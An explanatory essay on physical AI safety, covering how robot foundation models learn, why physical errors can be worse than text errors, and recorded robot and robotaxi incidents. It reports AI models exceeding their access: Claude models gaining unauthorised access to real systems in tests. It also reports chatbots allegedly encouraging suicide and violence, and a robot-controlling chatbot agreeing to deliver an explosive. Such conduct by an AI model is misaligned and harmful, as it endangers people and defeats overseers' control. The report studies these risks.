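# The safety of physical AI: what robot errors can do, why training data is scarce, and how safety can be shown

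## What physical AI is, and the terms used for its failures

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses the world and moves a machine in it, such as a robot arm in a warehouse, a humanoid (a robot with roughly the build of a person) or a driverless car. Unlike a language model, which outputs text or computer commands, a physical AI system outputs movement, and people may be in the machine's path.

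Robots have worked in factories for decades, and engineers know a good deal about keeping people away from them. The safety of physical AI is a newer subject because large trained models now choose the robots' movements. The main questions are whether and why such a model's mistakes do more harm than mistakes in text, how much a shortage of training data keeps the models unreliable, and how to show that a given robot is safe enough to use.

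### The sense-act loop

The older kind of industrial robot follows a path that an engineer has programmed. The arm repeats this path thousands of times a day, behind a fence that keeps people out of its reach. It needs very little information about its surroundings because the engineer has arranged for each part to arrive in the same place and orientation. If a part arrives crooked, the arm usually makes the same motion anyway.

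The running example in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), is a robot told to "find the cup, wash it, and place it at the specified location". The robot has to work out the movements itself, because nobody can program them in advance for a kitchen they have never seen.

A robot told to clean a cup starts by taking measurements. Cameras supply images, encoders measure how far each joint has turned, and touch sensors register contact. These measurements arrive at different rates, with different amounts of noise and delay, and they are incomplete. An image can show the cup's shape, for example, but leave its weight and slipperiness uncertain. A model uses the measurements and the instruction to select an action, such as moving the gripper to the handle. A controller, which is separate software, turns that action into motor commands that move the arm. The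 sensors then measure again, and the model uses the new measurements to choose the next action. This cycle, called the sense-act loop, repeats many times before the cup is clean.

Every pass changes the scene for the next one. A reach towards the cup can block the camera's view of it, while a gentle push can reveal how the cup responds to force. The kitchen also keeps changing while the model computes, so the target the camera saw may be out of date by the time the arm gets there. Designers can deal with this by running a slow process that plans the task and a fast one that corrects contact.

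The loop means the robot can notice its own mistakes, but only if it measures something that would reveal them. As Gao and colleagues point out, a series of successful motions does not establish that the cup is clean. Unless the robot tests for cleanliness separately, it can put a dirty cup on the shelf and record the task as complete.

### Robot foundation models and how they learn

A robot foundation model is a large model that has learned from varied data and controls a robot across many tasks, often from plain-language instructions. Many are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and words and output motor commands. According to 1X (2026), a company that makes home robots, developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from internet-scale data how pictures and words go together, and add an output that predicts robot actions. The model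 has therefore learned a great deal about cups before it is trained to move one.

That knowledge is uneven because, according to 1X, the original training favours recognising and describing things over predicting how they move when pushed. 1X has an interest in making this criticism, since it is presenting a rival design, but Gao and colleagues similarly argue that recognising a new cup does not establish how to grip it. One response is the world-action model, which NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes as a fast-growing alternative. It builds on a model trained to predict video, and it predicts both how the scene will change and what the robot should do.

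In some robots, the large model only picks from a list of ready-made skills, such as "grasp" or "rinse", and conventional software carries them out. An engineer can read the list and remove skills from it. A VLA has no comparable list to inspect, because it outputs a stream of numbers that control the robot's joints.

Most of what a VLA learns about movement comes from imitation learning, which means training a model to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. The recordings often come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains how one recording becomes training data. While the operator moves the robot, a computer stores the robot's state and the camera images. In training, the model receives the state and images from one moment and predicts what the robot did next, for instance as a set of joint angles. The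 training software compares the prediction with the recorded action and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

In symbols, let *o* be what the robot measured at some moment, *l* the instruction, *a* the recorded action and π(*o*, *l*) the model's prediction. A simple version of the training adjusts the model to minimise the sum of

‖π(*o*, *l*) − *a*‖²

over all the recorded moments. Harm appears nowhere in this formula. The model learns to keep the cup clear of the tap because the operators kept it clear. But a deviation of two centimetres towards a bystander's hand costs exactly as much in training as two centimetres away from it. Developers can add other objectives, and some do, but plain imitation carries over only as much caution as the demonstrations happened to contain.

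Teleoperated recordings fit the robot's real abilities because they come from the robot itself. They are also expensive, because each one ties up a machine and a person, and Potter notes that no public stock of robot data compares with the text on the internet. Once robots are at work, teleoperation also lets a person take over remotely when one gets stuck.

A robot does not necessarily learn from what happens while it works. Gao and colleagues distinguish execution from training. During execution, a new measurement can change the robot's next action without changing its model. A robot that scalds somebody on Monday may run the same model on Tuesday, unless its developers have retrained the model and released a new version.

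### Error, failure, hazard and harm

In ordinary speech, a robot "fails" whether it drops a cup or breaks somebody's finger, so safety work needs more precise terms. An error is a wrong choice by the model. A failure is a task the robot does not complete. A hazard is a condition that could cause harm, such as a moving arm near a person or a cup of very hot water. Harm is injury or serious damage to property.

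An error sometimes leads to a failure, the failure to a hazard and the hazard to harm, but any of these steps can be missing.

Suppose the model chooses to hold the wet cup by its rim when it should have used the handle. The cup begins to slip, the touch sensors detect the slip, and on the next pass through the loop the robot takes a better grip. The cup ends up clean and in its place, so the task has succeeded even though the model made an error. Counting only clean cups would miss this error, although the same choice with a heavier cup might result in the cup breaking.

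Now suppose the gripper closes and misses the cup. Gao and colleagues treat a missed grasp as an outcome whose cause is not yet known. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been a poor one for that cup, or the arm may have moved too late. Some of these are model errors, but a slow computer or a worn joint can cause the same miss even when the model chose well. Whatever the cause, the cup stays dirty and nobody gets hurt, so this is a failure without harm.

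Such failures are common in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan arm takes goods from the highest and lowest compartments of storage shelves. From January to March 2025 it attempted 5,157 extractions and completed 4,690 (90.9%), according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. About 19.4% of requests went to human workers because the planning step had failed. The article describes the consequences as extra trips for the shelves and possible congestion on the warehouse floor, which are a nuisance for Amazon but much less serious than an injury.

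Safety is hardest to measure when a robot completes its task but harms someone. A robot asked for a clean cup might wash it and put it in the right place, but hit a person standing at the sink with its elbow on the way. Or it might leave the cup full of scalding water within reach of a child. The instruction mentioned neither bystanders nor children, so both cases would be logged as successes if only the instruction were checked. The literal wording of the request seems the wrong standard for deciding whether the model made an error, because anyone who asks for a clean cup assumes the robot will not hit people while fetching it. A "wrong choice" is therefore best understood as one that is wrong for the situation, including the parts of it that nobody thought to mention. This makes errors harder to count, since somebody has to judge what the situation called for.

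Harm can also occur without any error by the model. A person may lunge across the arm's path faster than the arm can brake. The cup may have a crack that the sensors could not detect. In teleoperation, the human operator may make the mistake. Potter mentions accidents in which operators forgot they were still controlling a robot and moved suddenly, in a way the machine could not handle.

Hazards need separate attention because they are present even when nothing fails. The moving arm is a hazard during every successful wash. A failure can add new hazards. For example, a dropped cup leaves shards on the floor, and whether they cause harm depends on whether someone walks through the kitchen barefoot. A traditional fence keeps people out of the arm's reach but leaves the arm as dangerous as before.

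A robot's success rate, the share of attempts in which it completes its task, is no substitute for its harm rate, which is how often it injures someone or does serious damage per task, hour or mile. A clumsy robot that stops immediately after each miss could have a low success rate without ever hurting anyone, while a far more capable one could complete most of its tasks and still injure people.

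### Risk and assurance

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, and then to add up the results for all the harms that could occur:

risk = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + …

where each *p* is the probability of one kind of harm and each *s* is its severity. Take some invented numbers. If the robot ruins a five-dollar cup once in 100 washes, the expected loss is five cents a wash. If it scalds someone once in a million washes, and we put the severity of a scald at $50,000, the expected loss is also five cents. Few people would regard these as equally acceptable. Multiplication hides the difference, so it is often better to keep probability and severity apart and to set much stricter limits on the probability of severe harm.

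The probability also has to be stated per unit of use, such as per wash, because the number of people hurt depends on how much the robots do. If a robot scalds someone once per million washes, the risk to a single household is remote. At the same risk per wash, 10,000 robots each washing ten cups a day would wash a million cups in ten days and scald about one person in that time.

Gao and colleagues describe safety as keeping risks within stated limits while a robot learns and while it operates. On this view, a safe robot still carries some risk, and calling it safe means little until someone states the limits.

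Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety. A robot may be safe even though nobody has good grounds for believing it. Unjustified confidence is probably more worrying, as when an audience trusts a robot after watching a smooth demonstration for a few minutes. With the older robot, an engineer can read the program, measure how far the arm reaches and put the fence beyond that distance. A VLA comes with no list of the movements it will make, so the evidence has to come from testing, from limits that hold whatever movement the model outputs, or from both. Retraining can also make the evidence out of date, because the new version may act differently in situations where the old one did well. Gao and colleagues therefore call for validation of the new version before release.

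### The scale of use in late 2026

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robots. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000 shipments worldwide for the first half of the year and forecasts more than 50,000 for the full year. The firm later counted more than 16,000 for the third quarter and more than 38,000 for January to September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Other first-half totals range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, as listed in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). IDC (2026), another market research firm, puts more than 85% of 2025 humanoid deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Amazon has built a model with 62 billion parameters to drive robots, and it already runs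 on 500 of them, according to a December 2026 item in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Amazon has over a million robots, most of which only carry things. Scott Dresser, a vice president of its robotics business, told Ars Technica in October that the arms able to grasp goods numbered in the thousands, as reported by 虎嗅网. Driverless cars reach far more of the public. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

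## Why a physical mistake can do more harm than a wrong answer

A failure of judgment in a text interface gives the user a typo or a made-up fact, while the same failure in the physical world may be irreversible (Barez, 2026, *AI robots can go rogue*). Vijay Kumar, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly warns, in an article by Scheffler, of actions with "inertia, momentum and irreversible effects".

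As it stands, the contrast is unfair to robots, because it compares a mild text error with a severe physical one. A robot that puts a cup on the wrong shelf has also made a mistake, and a chatbot that talks a sick man out of seeing a doctor has done worse than print a typo. The argument needs to say what it is about movement that makes an error more harmful. It has five premises:

1. No person stands between a robot's output and its effect.
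2. Moving bodies carry energy.
3. Injury and breakage often cannot be undone.
4. The action unfolds faster than a person can review it.
5. Stopping is not always safe.

### No person between the output and its effect

A robot can act on a mistake before anyone has a chance to catch it. Suppose a model wrongly judges that a cup of scalding water is empty. If the model is a chatbot, it prints "the cup is empty", and the reader sees the steam and ignores the answer. If the model controls a robot, the robot turns the cup upside down over the drying rack and scalds whoever has their hands in the sink.

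Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab for the safety of physical AI, base their definition of the field on this premise. They include only systems that act directly in the physical world and exclude those that act through people.

People do not reliably stop a wrong answer from causing harm, however, because they act on what they read. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's claim that wrong medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung). *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) describes two other suits, both over deaths. In one, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning his suicide. The other alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who then killed his mother. The companies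 contest some of these allegations. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

The pastor's case is the closest to an ordinary model error. If his account is right, a person stood between the output and the harm but did not prevent it because he could not tell that the advice was wrong. The early signs of an embolism are harder to recognise than steam. A human intermediary therefore protects against the errors they can spot and are willing to resist.

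Software agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers, raise a different problem for the premise because often no one reads their output. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic later counted four such incidents in its own evaluations, where the models had been told they were in a simulation, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing. The premise is true of robots, but the distinction it draws is between systems that act and systems that advise. A software agent with live access therefore belongs in the same category as a robot, even though it has no body.

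### The energy in a moving body

A standing humanoid stores energy simply by being upright. If it falls, gravity releases

*E* = *mgh*

where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *h* is the distance its centre of mass drops. For a 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 m, that is 60 × 9.81 × 0.8, or about 470 joules. The model does not have to command anything violent for this to happen. A loss of balance or power is enough.

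One US rule for small drones, reproduced by Rupprecht Law, requires that an impact injure a person less severely than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) of energy. The falling robot releases more than 30 times as much. An old rule of thumb gives an 80-joule blow to the head a 30% chance of being fatal, but sUAS News' *Defining a Lowest Risk UAS Category* (2017) traces the underlying estimates to very old data on shrapnel, which is a poor model for a blunt, padded or plastic-covered machine. Humanoids are also getting heavier. Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the larger ones are approaching 200 pounds. At that weight, the same drop would release about 710 joules. A two-tonne driverless car at 15 metres per second carries 225,000 joules.

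The weak point in this calculation is that the energy a robot releases is different from the energy a person absorbs. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, work through the standard model of a collision, which treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for the flesh. When it is most compressed, robot and body part are moving together at the same speed, and the energy stored in the flesh is

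Δ*K* = ½ · *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ) · *v*²

Here *m*ᵣ is the robot's effective mass (the share of its mass that takes part in the collision), *m*ₕ is the body part's effective mass, and *v* is the speed of approach. The rest of the robot's energy stays in the motion of the robot and body part together.

A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg moving at 1 m/s carries 5 joules of kinetic energy. The international specification for robots working near people gives a human forearm an effective mass of 2 kg. If the forearm is free to move, the calculated energy absorbed by the flesh is 0.83 joules. If it is trapped against a table, it cannot recoil and absorbs nearly all 5 joules, about six times as much. Someone lying under a falling humanoid is closer to the trapped case, but 470 joules is an upper limit on the energy from the fall itself, because the floor and the robot's structure absorb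 some of it and only part of the machine may land on the person.

Designers can also make an impact of the same energy less harmful by spreading it over more time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre onto a force sensor. A 12 mm layer of a material that stiffens on impact cut the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. They then padded a 42 kg humanoid, which survived repeated falls. Robots can also learn to fall with less force. In simulation, *SafeFall* (2025) reduced the peak contact force by 68.3% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk as it fell. However, the falling controller was scored on damage to the robot, and it learned to throw out an arm to shield its head, which might injure a child standing beside it.

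Energy is a poor measure of how dangerous a robot is overall, because some physical injuries take little energy. A knife in the gripper concentrates a small force on a tiny area, and scalding water burns at any speed. Energy does explain why a heavy machine can hurt someone simply by going out of control, which no text output can do.

### Damage that cannot be undone

Alt and colleagues call direct interaction with the environment the most dangerous property of physical AI, because its consequences are often irreversible. If a robot injures someone, for example, restoring an earlier version of its model does not undo the injury.

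Whether an error can be undone depends on the harm it causes, though, and both physical and text systems can cause permanent harm. Many physical errors are reversible. Someone can move a misplaced cup, and a missed grasp leaves nothing to repair. Chatbots, meanwhile, have allegedly contributed to people's deaths, and if a model sends a confidential file to the wrong person, nobody can make that person forget it.

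A careful software team can still often avoid irreversible errors by letting an agent work on a copy of a database and discarding the result if it is bad. A robot can rehearse in simulation, but once it acts in a real kitchen, engineers can't go back to a spare copy of the room and the people in it, so its mistakes are more likely to be irreversible.

### Action faster than review

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer can think about it for an hour or ask a doctor before acting on it. A robot's mistake can leave much less time to intervene. A robot arm moving at 1 m/s covers the last 30 centimetres to somebody's hand in 0.3 seconds. An object in free fall drops 0.8 metres in 0.4 seconds. A toppling robot starts more slowly because it pivots about its feet, but a supervisor would still have very little time to do anything useful. Alt and colleagues point out that part of any robot's software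 has to run in a fast control loop, so an automatic check on it has to be fast as well.

It is even easier for software to work faster than people can review. When Anthropic searched its records for more incidents like the four it had found, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and the company used Claude to review them. No human team could have read them all, let alone approved each step as it happened.

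A developer can usually make a software agent wait for approval. If the agent wants to delete a directory, it can ask first, and the directory stays as it is until someone answers. A robot can also ask before it picks up a pan of hot oil, but if the pan starts to slip while the robot is carrying it, the robot can't keep everything still while it waits for approval. People can review a robot's plan in advance, but much of the danger lies in the movements that carry it out.

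Slowing the robot down helps considerably, because halving an arm's speed doubles the time available to react and cuts the arm's kinetic energy to a quarter. But the robot also gets less done, and slowing it down doesn't help with falls, where gravity determines the speed.

### When stopping is dangerous

In engineering, a safe state is a condition that a machine can enter after a fault and in which it harms nobody. For most machines, this means standing still. A chatbot can easily reach a safe state by no longer producing text.

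Stopping or cutting the power does not always make a physical machine safe. A car travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway, braking firmly at 6 m/s², needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop, and then it is a stationary obstacle in a lane of fast traffic. A robot holding a heavy box over someone's feet may drop it if the power goes off. If the robot freezes instead, the box stays above their feet. An arm that freezes after trapping a hand may keep pressing on it, and a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright.

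Cases like these have occurred. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into 12 kinds of accident. Falls onto a person were the most common, with 18 events. Eight events involved instability while a person and a robot carried something together, and six were mishaps during stopping or restarting. The counts don't measure how severe any injuries were.

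A robot's mistake need not do more harm than a wrong answer if the robot can stop safely, and many can. A slow arm bolted to the floor, with brakes on its joints and nothing in its gripper, can stop at almost any moment. Wheeled warehouse robots keep their distance from people and halt when someone comes too close. An expert interviewed in the engineering magazine Tech Briefs says this approach works poorly for humanoids because their main value lies in touching things.

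Stopping can also go wrong in software. A program that halts halfway through transferring records may leave them inconsistent. Programmers can prevent this by making the whole change take effect at once or not at all, but a robot has no equivalent when it stops halfway through lifting a sofa. Stopping is therefore unsafe for particular machines at particular moments, which tend to be when the robot is doing something useful.

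### Reach, and faults that a whole fleet shares

All five premises concern what happens when one error occurs, but they leave out how many people an error can reach. Errors in text can reach far more people than a robot's errors can. *Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google's classroom products containing its Gemini model have more than 150 million student users. A flaw in how the model handles a distressed teenager could affect any of them, and *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reports one family's claim that it did. Malicious code can also reach many people. Law360's *Google Sues Phishing Ring Over Using AI To Build Scam Sites* reports Google's allegation that a criminal group used AI tools to build scam websites that defrauded over 100,000 people. The alleged scam is deliberate misuse,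 not a model's mistake, but it shows how many people digital output can reach. A robot can hurt only the people near it, and humanoid makers ship only tens of thousands of machines a year.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day and one in 10 million seriously harms the user, which comes to ten people a day. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each doing ten tasks a day, would seriously injure the same number if one task in 10,000 caused such an injury. Each robot task would then be a thousand times as likely to cause serious harm as a conversation.

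A common argument is that robots share software. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the founding paper of the new nonprofit Physical AI Safety Institute, argues that as fleets grow, a single compromised model or update channel will affect many machines at once. The reasoning is sound, but the paper gives no case of this happening to a fleet of robots.

Suppose 10,000 robots each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a dangerous fault on any given day. If the faults are independent, about one robot fails each day. If they all come from a single shared cause, every robot fails on the same day, about once every 27 years on average. The long-run average number of faults is the same, but the shared failure is much harder to cope with because hospitals and repair crews that can handle one accident a day cannot handle 10,000 at once. It is also harder to predict, since the operator could learn almost nothing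 about the risk from years without a fault.

Most faults shared by a fleet of robots would cause separate accidents rather than make the whole fleet fail at once. If a model misjudges glass tables, every robot running it has the flaw, but the flaw only matters when a robot encounters a glass table, so the accidents happen one at a time in different homes. For the whole fleet to fail together, something has to affect every robot at once, such as a bad update installed overnight or an attacker who controls the update system. Companies can limit the damage from a bad update by sending each update to a few robots first.

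Shared software also makes repair easier, because one corrected version can fix every robot. However, updating a fleet is less straightforward than updating a chatbot. Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. Keeping every robot permanently connected would avoid some of these visits but create security and privacy risks. A fault in shared software can affect every robot in the fleet, but this does not make robots worse than chatbots in this respect, since all users of a chatbot share its software too.

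### Whether a body removes the need to persuade people

The Physical AI Safety Institute is less concerned with clumsy accidents than with models that pursue a harmful goal, either because their training went wrong (misalignment) or because someone misused them. It argues that a model without a body needs a human to do its physical work, and the human may refuse or give up. A capable robot could gather the parts of a weapon, assemble them and put the weapon in a crowded place without human help. Giving such a model a body would therefore remove an obstacle that currently protects us.

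Alt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to politics. A coup has always needed the support of many soldiers, but if an army were sufficiently automated, only a handful of people would have to agree to one.

The Institute illustrates its argument with a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man. According to O'Brien's report, the suit claims that he came to see Gemini as his wife and believed it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. In September 2025 he went there armed with knives. He had instructions to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot and leave no witnesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Gizmodo's *Google’s Chatbot Told Man to Give It an Android Body* describes the claim that the robot was to be the chatbot's "vessel". No truck came. Google says that Gemini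 is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, that it told Gavalas it was an AI and that it repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. The complaint alleges that his account triggered 38 safety flags without any intervention, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*.

The allegations don't fit well with the Institute's account, in which Gavalas gave up and went home, and an embodied model would not have been held back by a human. According to the complaint, Gavalas went to the place armed and ready, and the plan failed because there was no truck. A robot would have found no truck either. The Institute's account also stops before Gavalas's suicide a few days later. If the complaint is accurate, the case is better evidence that text alone can lead to a death than that human reluctance holds models back. The Institute also cautions that the behaviour grew out of a long conversation,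 and that it knows of no evidence that current models pursue such goals unprompted.

The general argument does not depend on this one case. Many people would refuse to help with an attack, so a machine that needed no accomplices would be more dangerous. The argument is weaker for misuse, because a person who wants to do harm can already act physically. A robot would let them do more than they could alone, and do it from a distance.

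The more immediate objection is that today's robots are too clumsy. The Institute concedes that frontier models can currently get humans to do things more easily than they can do them with a robot. It puts the success rates of published robot foundation models at around 80–90% on controlled benchmarks. A plan that needed 20 tasks in a row, each with a 90% chance of success and no second attempts, would work about 12% of the time. Alt and colleagues note that models trained on large robot datasets still fail on manipulation tasks they have not seen before, which would presumably include assembling a weapon.

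Clumsiness gives less protection than the calculation suggests, because some harmful acts are simple. Scheffler describes research in which a chatbot controlling a robot agreed to deliver an explosive device. Delivering an object takes little dexterity, though in that case a human supplied the intention and would have had to supply the bomb. The protection is also temporary if companies succeed in building capable general-purpose robots, for which they have raised over $18.7 billion by the Institute's count. A robot capable enough to sell as a household helper could also carry out a wider range of harmful tasks. Running the model on the robot itself, which avoids network delays, would also make it harder for the developer to stop owners or hackers from removing its safeguards. The argument is best read as a warning about capable robots if they are built, and it is little help in judging the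 risk from those on sale in 2026.

### Which physical errors are worse

A physical error is more likely than a text error to cause lasting injury when it brings a person into contact with something heavy, fast, sharp or hot, and when a reader of the comparable text would have had the time and knowledge to reject it. Nobody has a chance to intervene before the physical error does harm, and the machine may have no safe way to stop. For example, a robot arm that misjudges the position of someone's hand could seriously injure them, while the same mistake in an image caption would matter little.

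Some physical mistakes do less harm than a wrong answer. A missed grasp or a cup on the wrong shelf is much less serious than wrong medical advice that a patient follows. A robot differs from a software agent with access to live systems mainly in that it can injure someone directly. Both act without a person reading their output first, but the software agent often acts faster, and its mistakes can affect more people or systems.

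A robot's mistake can do more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer, but this doesn't settle which technology does more harm in total. Makers of humanoid robots told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no serious injury or death caused by one of their machines, while plaintiffs blame chatbots for several deaths. But chatbots have far more users, and the robot makers have an interest in a clean record. If robots become as common as chatbots, the greater danger of each error will matter much more than it does now.

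## Recorded injuries and near misses

Robots have killed people since at least 1979. Most of the recorded deaths happened in factories and involved machines following a programmed path, so they are better evidence about the dangers of moving machinery than about those of trained models. The first recorded incidents involving trained models came from driverless cars, and investigators have reconstructed one serious injury from these cars to within fractions of a second. There is much less public information about incidents involving humanoids.

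### Factory robots

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, 25, had to fetch parts by hand at a Ford plant in Michigan because of a problem with the automated inventory system. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes how he climbed to the third level of a storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. The machine kept running, and nobody found him for half an hour. This is the earliest known robot-related death in the United States. The main cause was how the plant organised the work, because Williams went into the rack while the robots were still running.

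Two more deaths soon afterwards had similar causes. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, jumped over a safety fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it. He then started the robot by accident, and it crushed him. In 1984 an American die-casting worker crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back of the robot trapped him against a fixed pole. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency that researches workplace injuries, investigated and reported in *Occupational Fatality* (1985) that neither he nor the other workers seemed to have recognised the danger of the pole. His decision to cross the rail and the layout of the site both contributed. NIOSH also called this the first documented robot-related death in the country, so it apparently didn't know about Williams, who had died six years before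 the report.

The most careful US count of deaths, by NIOSH researcher Layne (2023) in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 in 26 years. The national census of fatal work injuries had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to check that a robot was involved. In 32 of the 41 cases, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the person. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one case, a worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted and crushed him.

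Counts like this depend heavily on the method. In 2017 NIOSH said it had identified 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Layne covered two more years but found 41. The difference may be partly because Layne excluded cases where the word "robot" only described the victim's usual job. Layne still suspects that 41 is too low, because the search would miss any description that used none of the chosen words.

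The largest collection of nonfatal robot-related injuries comes from Ohio's state insurance system for injured workers. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 2,399 claims that matched their keywords. Three reviewers read each one and identified 1,076 that involved robots. About 85% of these were relatively minor, with no more than seven days off work. Six people were permanently unable to work, and their claims made up about half of the total cost of $8.3 million.

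Many of these injuries were unrelated to a robot choosing the wrong movement. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and a tenth from slips, trips and falls. In 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time. Suresh and colleagues also cite a separate study that found 77 robot-related incidents with severe injuries nationwide from 2015 to 2022, based on reports to the federal workplace safety regulator.

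Annual claims in Ohio roughly halved over the 20 years, and the number of deaths in Layne's study stayed between seven and nine in each period of about five years. Annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, so deaths and injuries per robot have probably fallen, though neither study had the data to calculate a rate. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may be part of the reason.

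### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless car ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. The car belonged to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The times below are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her.

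| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal. The Cruise car is approaching at about 5.5 mph. |
| −7.7 | The car predicts that she will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, in front of a human-driven Nissan, because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking first. |
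| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer. It is travelling at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It sets off again and drags her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. |
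| 8.8 | It stops for good. |

The Nissan driver hit her first and fled. The second collision would not have happened without the first, but the Cruise car also made things worse, before and after it hit her.

A learned model contributed to the accident by predicting that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time, so the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in its lane. She did clear the lane, but the higher speed left the car less time to react to anything unexpected. California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. The car's software also predicted that the Nissan's and the pedestrian's paths could cross, but did not account for a possible collision between them. The car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but it took another half a second to send the command.

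The car then dragged the pedestrian because its collision software wrongly classified the impact as one to the side of the car. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that this error led the car to pull over, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Pulling over was meant to make the situation safer by getting the car out of traffic. A mapping error also contributed. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never identified them as belonging to a person. The car eventually stopped because it detected that its wheels were slipping. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

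Exponent found that the hardware and software had worked as designed. However, the design was inadequate for a person trapped under the car. The safe state in this case was standing still, and the car had already stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was moving again. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for them.

Cruise then gave an incomplete account of the crash. More than 100 people at the company knew about the dragging by the time it was briefing regulators and reporters, but the video it showed reporters ended at the impact. Cruise's first two reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said the state's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at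 a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November.

### Waymo cars in closed lanes

Waymo cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction at least 13 times in the spring of 2026, six of them in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. According to The American Bazaar (2026), NHTSA said the cars may have failed to detect the closure signs or may have given priority to avoiding another hazard. Better sign detection would not fix the second problem. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June and restricted them from driving on highways.

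The problem returned after freeway service resumed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter such lanes less often. On 9 November, three Waymo cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. The next day, another tried to overtake police who were holding back freeway traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

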